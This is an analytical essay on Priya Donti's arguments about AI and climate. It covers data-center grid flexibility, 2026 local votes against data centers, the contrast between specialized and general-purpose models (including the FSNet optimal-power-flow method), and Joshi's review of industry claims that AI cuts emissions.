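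The idea is sound, but the evidence is still limited. Sivaram sells the software, and he mentions six completed demonstrations with Nvidia but doesn't say how much power they cut, for how long, or how much computing they delayed. He says a site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia will start up later in 2026, which would be a much better test. In March, Reuters' *Stressed US grid forcing data centers to get more flexible* (2026) described most such efforts as pilots. Trabish's *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (2026) reported that utilities and data center companies were still looking for common operating guidelines in June.

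Even if it works perfectly, flexibility barely changes how much energy a data center uses. If a 100 MW site cuts its power by a quarter for 100 hours a year, it avoids 2,500 MWh out of 876,000, or about 0.3%, and it may use much of that later when it runs the delayed jobs. The effect on emissions depends on which power plants run at the new times. *How data centers can better manage energy use* (Dizikes, 2026) describes a study which found that moving data centers' use away from peak hours could lower average energy costs in the US, but that the environmental effect would differ by region. The alliance also accepts on-site generation as flexibility, so a data center could help the grid by burning gas or diesel in its own generators.

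Flexibility may also increase total consumption. The extra 100 GW of data centers would use up to 876 TWh a year, nearly as much as the International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030. That would be a major success for the alliance, but for Donti it would make the question of how much growth to accommodate more urgent, since a crowded grid would limit that growth less.

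### How US voters are choosing

Some US voters made this choice directly on November 3, 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centers in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, and five others banned all data centers. One Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

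In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters opposed having the city council approve AI data centers, according to *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). The vote was advisory, and towns with organized opposition are probably more likely to hold such votes. But the opposition isn't limited to those towns. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

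These results support Donti's view that communities don't have to accept whatever growth the industry wants. They are weaker evidence that people share her reasons. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, and Trapnell also mentions water, land and noise. Voters decided whether to allow or restrict data centers, not whether new wind power should go to them or to something else. A developer that loses a vote can also try another town, which may have a dirtier grid.

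## Whether AI's climate uses justify its energy use

Technology companies often answer objections to new data centers by saying that AI will cut more emissions than it causes. Ketan Joshi, an analyst who reviewed such claims for several environmental groups, calls this the most prominent defense of the industry's growth (Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*). Donti said in the Masters of Scale interview that people often ask her whether AI's uses in the electricity sector will make up for the energy it consumes. She answered that the AI providing those benefits and the AI consuming the energy are "usually not the same type of AI." Most climate work uses small models built for one job, while the rush to build data centers is mainly for large general-purpose ones.

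An invented ledger shows what goes wrong when someone adds the two together. The figures are millions of tonnes of CO2 a year.

| | Emitted by computing | Avoided by uses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 1 | 100 | −99 |
| Large models | 60 | 5 | +55 |
| All AI | 61 | 105 | −44 |

A company could truthfully say that AI as a whole saves 44 million tonnes. But if the industry doubled its large models, and their savings doubled too, AI as a whole would add 11 million tonnes, even with the small models still saving 99 million.

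This only works if the two rows are independent. If small models rely on chips, software or research that exists because of large ones, some of the savings belong in the second row. With these numbers, large models would break even if 55 of the 100 million tonnes depended on them. David Rolnick, who co-founded Climate Change AI with Donti, wrote on LinkedIn that "we can have the former without the latter," while Donti is more careful and says "usually."

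Projections support her view of where the energy goes. Joshi cites scenarios from Schneider Electric, an energy equipment company, in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as other AI in 2030. But the International Energy Agency (IEA) attributes only about half of data center growth through 2030 to the servers most associated with AI, though it says this could be an underestimate.

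### Investment and benefits

In January 2026, Donti used the same distinction to argue that society's AI investments don't match the benefits it wants. She told MIT News that the technologies now expanding are "incredibly resource-intensive" but would not provide most of AI's possible benefits in the energy sector. She added that she wasn't calling them useless.

Most customers don't buy chatbots to help the climate. A model that does nothing for the grid may still be worth its electricity to people who use it to write software. Donti's judgment is therefore a good answer to a company that cites climate benefits to justify a data center, but a weaker one to a company that says only that people want its product.

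Donti told the podcast that the right approach is between a general model and a separate model for every task, but closer to the task-specific end. Several grid tasks involve the same wires and physics, so one model could learn from all of them. She would start with a task and add related ones, whereas developers now start with a general model and look for uses.

### Why grid operators approximate

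Donti's research shows why grids need specialized methods. Optimal power flow calculates which generators should run, and how much power each should produce, to meet demand at the lowest cost within the grid's physical limits. Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts (MW). A distant plant charges $20 per megawatt-hour, but its line can carry only 60 MW. A plant in the city charges $50. The cheapest workable schedule is 60 MW from the distant plant and 40 MW from the local one, which costs $3,200 an hour.

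A real grid has thousands of such limits, and alternating current makes the calculation harder. The flow on a line depends on the voltages at both ends and on the sine and cosine of the angle between them, which is how far one voltage wave is ahead of the other. Because these relationships are nonlinear, a solver for the full problem, AC optimal power flow, can stop at a schedule that is better than similar ones but isn't the best.

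Operators often use a simpler version called DC optimal power flow, which treats voltages as fixed, ignores losses and replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself. The last simplification overstates the sine by about 0.5% at 10 degrees and almost 5% at 30 degrees.

Donti told Roberts that operators schedule generators using approximate physics, then let automatic controls correct the errors. Heavy spinning machinery in conventional power plants slows changes in the grid's frequency, which gives operators some room for error. As wind and solar replace those plants, the frequency can change faster and operators have less room for error.

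Donti pointed out that a reader can usually correct a slightly wrong sentence from a chatbot, but an error of the same size in running a grid can cause a large blackout. On a system supplying 30,000 MW, roughly Britain's average demand, a 2% error is 600 MW, the amount 500,000 US homes use. Operators keep reserves for such errors, so this needn't cause a blackout, but reserves cost money and often burn gas. Overloading a line is more dangerous, because the line may disconnect and shift its power onto other lines.

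### Building the limits into the model

A trained neural network can predict a schedule in a fraction of a second, but the schedule will almost never satisfy every limit exactly. In the city example, taking 61 MW from the distant plant and 39 MW from the local one costs $3,170, which is $30 less than the best workable schedule only because it overloads the line. Training a network just to lower costs therefore pushes it toward breaking the limits.

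*FSNet* (Nguyen and Donti, 2025) deals with this in two steps. A neural network predicts a schedule, then a conventional algorithm adjusts it until it breaks almost no limits. If the network predicts 61 MW and 38 MW, the schedule is 1 MW short of demand and 1 MW over the line's limit. The algorithm squares and adds these errors, which gives 2, and repeatedly changes the schedule to reduce that total, ending at 60 MW and 40 MW.

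During training, the network tries to minimize:

cost of the corrected schedule + (ρ/2) × (distance between guess and correction)²

The number ρ sets how much the distance matters. The network learns to make cheap guesses that need little correction, without needing a set of solved problems.

Nguyen and Donti tested FSNet mostly on invented mathematical problems. For each standard problem, they generated 10,000 versions, using 7,000 for training and 2,000 for the final test. They also tested it on AC optimal power flow for two standard test grids, with 30 and 118 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect).

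| Problem | Speed compared with a conventional solver, one problem at a time |
|---|---|
| Convex, 100 variables | 0.8 to 18 times |
| Smooth nonconvex, 100 variables | 2.7 to 117 times |
| Nonsmooth nonconvex, 100 variables | 7 to 80 times |
| AC optimal power flow, 30 buses | 3 times |
| AC optimal power flow, 118 buses | 11 times |

On convex problems, where a solver can't get stuck on a second-best answer, the costs of FSNet's solutions were on average within 0.2% of the best possible at the standard size. On the grids, they were within 1% of the conventional solver's. FSNet broke almost no limits, while networks that were only penalized for breaking limits broke them significantly.

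MIT News' *A faster problem-solving tool that guarantees feasibility* reported that FSNet cut solving times "by orders of magnitude." It did so on many of the invented problems, especially when a graphics chip solved thousands at once, but the gains on the power grid problems were much smaller. The conventional solvers ran on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics chip. Real grids can have thousands of buses, and Nguyen and Donti say that scaling to extremely large problems remains open. The guarantee in the headline depends on mathematical assumptions that some of the test problems don't meet, although FSNet still did well on them.

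These results support Donti's view that progress on grids depends on building physics into the AI models, which enlarging a chatbot wouldn't do. They don't show that FSNet reduces emissions. In 2023 Donti told Roberts that AI for optimizing and controlling grids was still largely at the research stage. One reason, she said, is that no exact digital copy of a grid exists for testing new methods. Forecasting is easier to introduce because an operator can run a new forecast alongside the old one and compare them.

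### The British forecasting example

Donti's main forecasting example is Open Climate Fix's work with National Grid ESO, which she believed had halved the error in demand forecasts. If the error had been 600 MW, the operator could then plan for an error of 300 MW.

But when she told Roberts that "they" had cut the error, she could have meant the nonprofit, the operator or both, and she didn't say how far ahead the forecasts looked. She also described demand and solar forecasts together, although the cloud images she mentioned were for the solar ones. The example shows that a grid operator found the work worth pursuing, but it is too vague for anyone to calculate the emissions saved.

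The evidence that grids need better forecasting is stronger than the evidence that AI provides it. Verdict reported that David Adkins of National Grid, which owns much of Britain's transmission network, said variable renewables make traditional forecasting less effective. The same article described a growing gap of hundreds of megawatts between older models' forecasts and actual demand.

### Small models can also raise emissions

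Donti told Roberts that AI accelerates whatever systems use it, so it matters who can pay for it. She expected companies to use AI wherever there was the most money to spend on it, so it would help oil and gas more than renewables as long as oil and gas had more money.

A model's size is a good guide to its electricity use but a poor one to whether its purpose is good for the climate, because a model that looks for oil can be just as specialized as one that forecasts sunshine. If small models also helped companies produce oil and gas that added 80 million tonnes of emissions, their net saving would fall from 99 million tonnes to 19 million. AI as a whole would then add 36 million tonnes instead of saving 44 million.

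Rana el Kaliouby, the podcast's host, said that the investor Reid Hoffman had called AI the "platinum bullet" for climate change. Donti disagreed, saying that AI usually plays a supporting role, since a solar forecast helps only if it changes someone's decision. She made a partial exception for next-generation power grids, which she couldn't imagine optimizing without AI.

She also said that people sometimes push other agendas by co-opting the message that AI can help the climate, and that they co-opt the word "democratization" in a similar way. Donti uses the word to mean that more people can shape AI tools, while others mean that more people can use them. She favors her meaning partly because India's energy systems need different AI from America's, and because many climate problems lack the huge datasets that large models require.

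### Checking the industry's claims

Joshi's review, published in February 2026, is the most direct test of Donti's distinction. He collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions, drawn from eight sources: two chapters of an IEA report, a paper led by the economist Nicholas Stern, four Microsoft publications and Google's 2025 environmental report. He classified 150 of the claims (97%) as about "traditional" AI. The other four concerned consumer generative AI, such as chatbots, and all came from one 2023 Microsoft document.

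He also checked what evidence the sources cited:

| Best evidence cited | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Corporate publications | 29% |
| Published academic research | 26% |
| Other, including media and unpublished papers | 8% |

The 97% figure strongly supports Donti, but it partly depends on how Joshi defined his categories. His "traditional" group includes narrow generative tools, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports. This grouping fits Donti's argument, which is about size and breadth, but it means the review doesn't show that generative methods are useless for climate work. Joshi also counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions, so a minor efficiency gain counted as much as a major one.

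The groups behind the review include Beyond Fossil Fuels, Stand.earth and Friends of the Earth U.S., which campaign against fossil fuels or corporate polluters. Joshi published his data, so others can check the coding.

One of his examples is a Google tool that maps roofs for solar panels. Google compared about 6 million tonnes of avoided emissions with about 1,000 tonnes from the tool's computing in 2024. But the 6 million tonnes was the lifetime saving from every solar installation the tool had supported, including those people would have built anyway. Even if the tool caused only 1% of that saving, it would still have avoided 60,000 tonnes, or 60 times its computing emissions. A small model can therefore be worth using even when weak evidence exaggerates its benefits.

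Donti's examples can have the same weakness. She told Roberts that Aionics, a startup, had cut battery design times by a factor of ten for some customers, but noted that this was the company's own figure.

### Could AI save more than it emits?

The IEA concluded that AI could cut far more emissions than powering it directly produces, if conditions allow the energy sector to use it widely. Joshi reports that Stern and his co-authors estimated a net benefit by 2035 equal to 36% of the emissions they measured.

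A net saving in emissions is plausible. Joshi cites an estimate by de Vries-Gao that AI caused 33 to 80 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2025. The world emits roughly 38 billion tonnes a year from energy, so AI's uses would offset even the higher figure if they cut that total by about 0.2%, after subtracting any increases they cause. Joshi calls the net-benefit defense "utterly implausible," but he didn't examine the modeling behind the large estimates, so his evidence doesn't support so strong a claim.

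But these estimates describe the emissions AI could save if people used it well, while data centers are already causing emissions. Even if the estimates are correct, they don't justify a particular data center, because AI can reduce emissions overall while each additional large model adds to them.

### When general-purpose models do specialist work

Donti's argument would face a bigger challenge if general-purpose models could do specialist science. She told Roberts that machine learning can speed up the search for better batteries and materials that capture CO2 by analyzing past experiments and suggesting which to try next. A general-purpose model would pose this challenge if, for example, it could do that job and one in ten of the materials it suggested worked in the laboratory.

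That would weaken any general claim that specialist science needs specialist models. A success rate of one in ten could be very useful in a laboratory, where a failure wastes only one experiment, but it would be useless for running a grid.

A general-purpose model could still help grids by writing the software for a small model that runs for years. Some of the small model's savings should then be credited to the large model. Donti's distinction fits most of the climate uses in Joshi's review, but it is weaker for scientific discovery than for running grids, because a laboratory can catch a model's mistakes before they do harm. Even if a few thousand scientific runs were very valuable for the climate, though, that wouldn't justify the energy used for billions of everyday requests.

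### What Donti wants governments to do

Donti helped write a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. The report advised policymakers on how to align AI with climate action. She told Roberts that governments should provide data and digital infrastructure, help put research into practice, and train people to build AI and to run organizations that use it. She also suggested adding AI experts to the panels that judge climate proposals and giving AI funding programs a climate focus, but she didn't want governments to limit climate funding to projects that use AI.

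Donti told the EPRI seminar that researchers working on power grids need more open data, which can include synthetic data where the real data is too sensitive to share. They also need simulators that range from basic to advanced, agreed tests of whether a method works, open-source software, and closer contact with grid operators. She noted that none of this is specific to AI, so much of it would be worth funding even if AI helped less than she hopes.

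Funding is a problem, however. Donti told the podcast that the US government had canceled a large Department of Energy consortium on energy planning that she belonged to. Private investors can fund profitable work, but she said biodiversity projects often depend on nonprofits with little money.

These policies would increase the savings from small models but wouldn't limit the emissions from large ones. To limit those emissions, Donti relies on mandatory reporting, less waste and decisions about which uses get clean power first.
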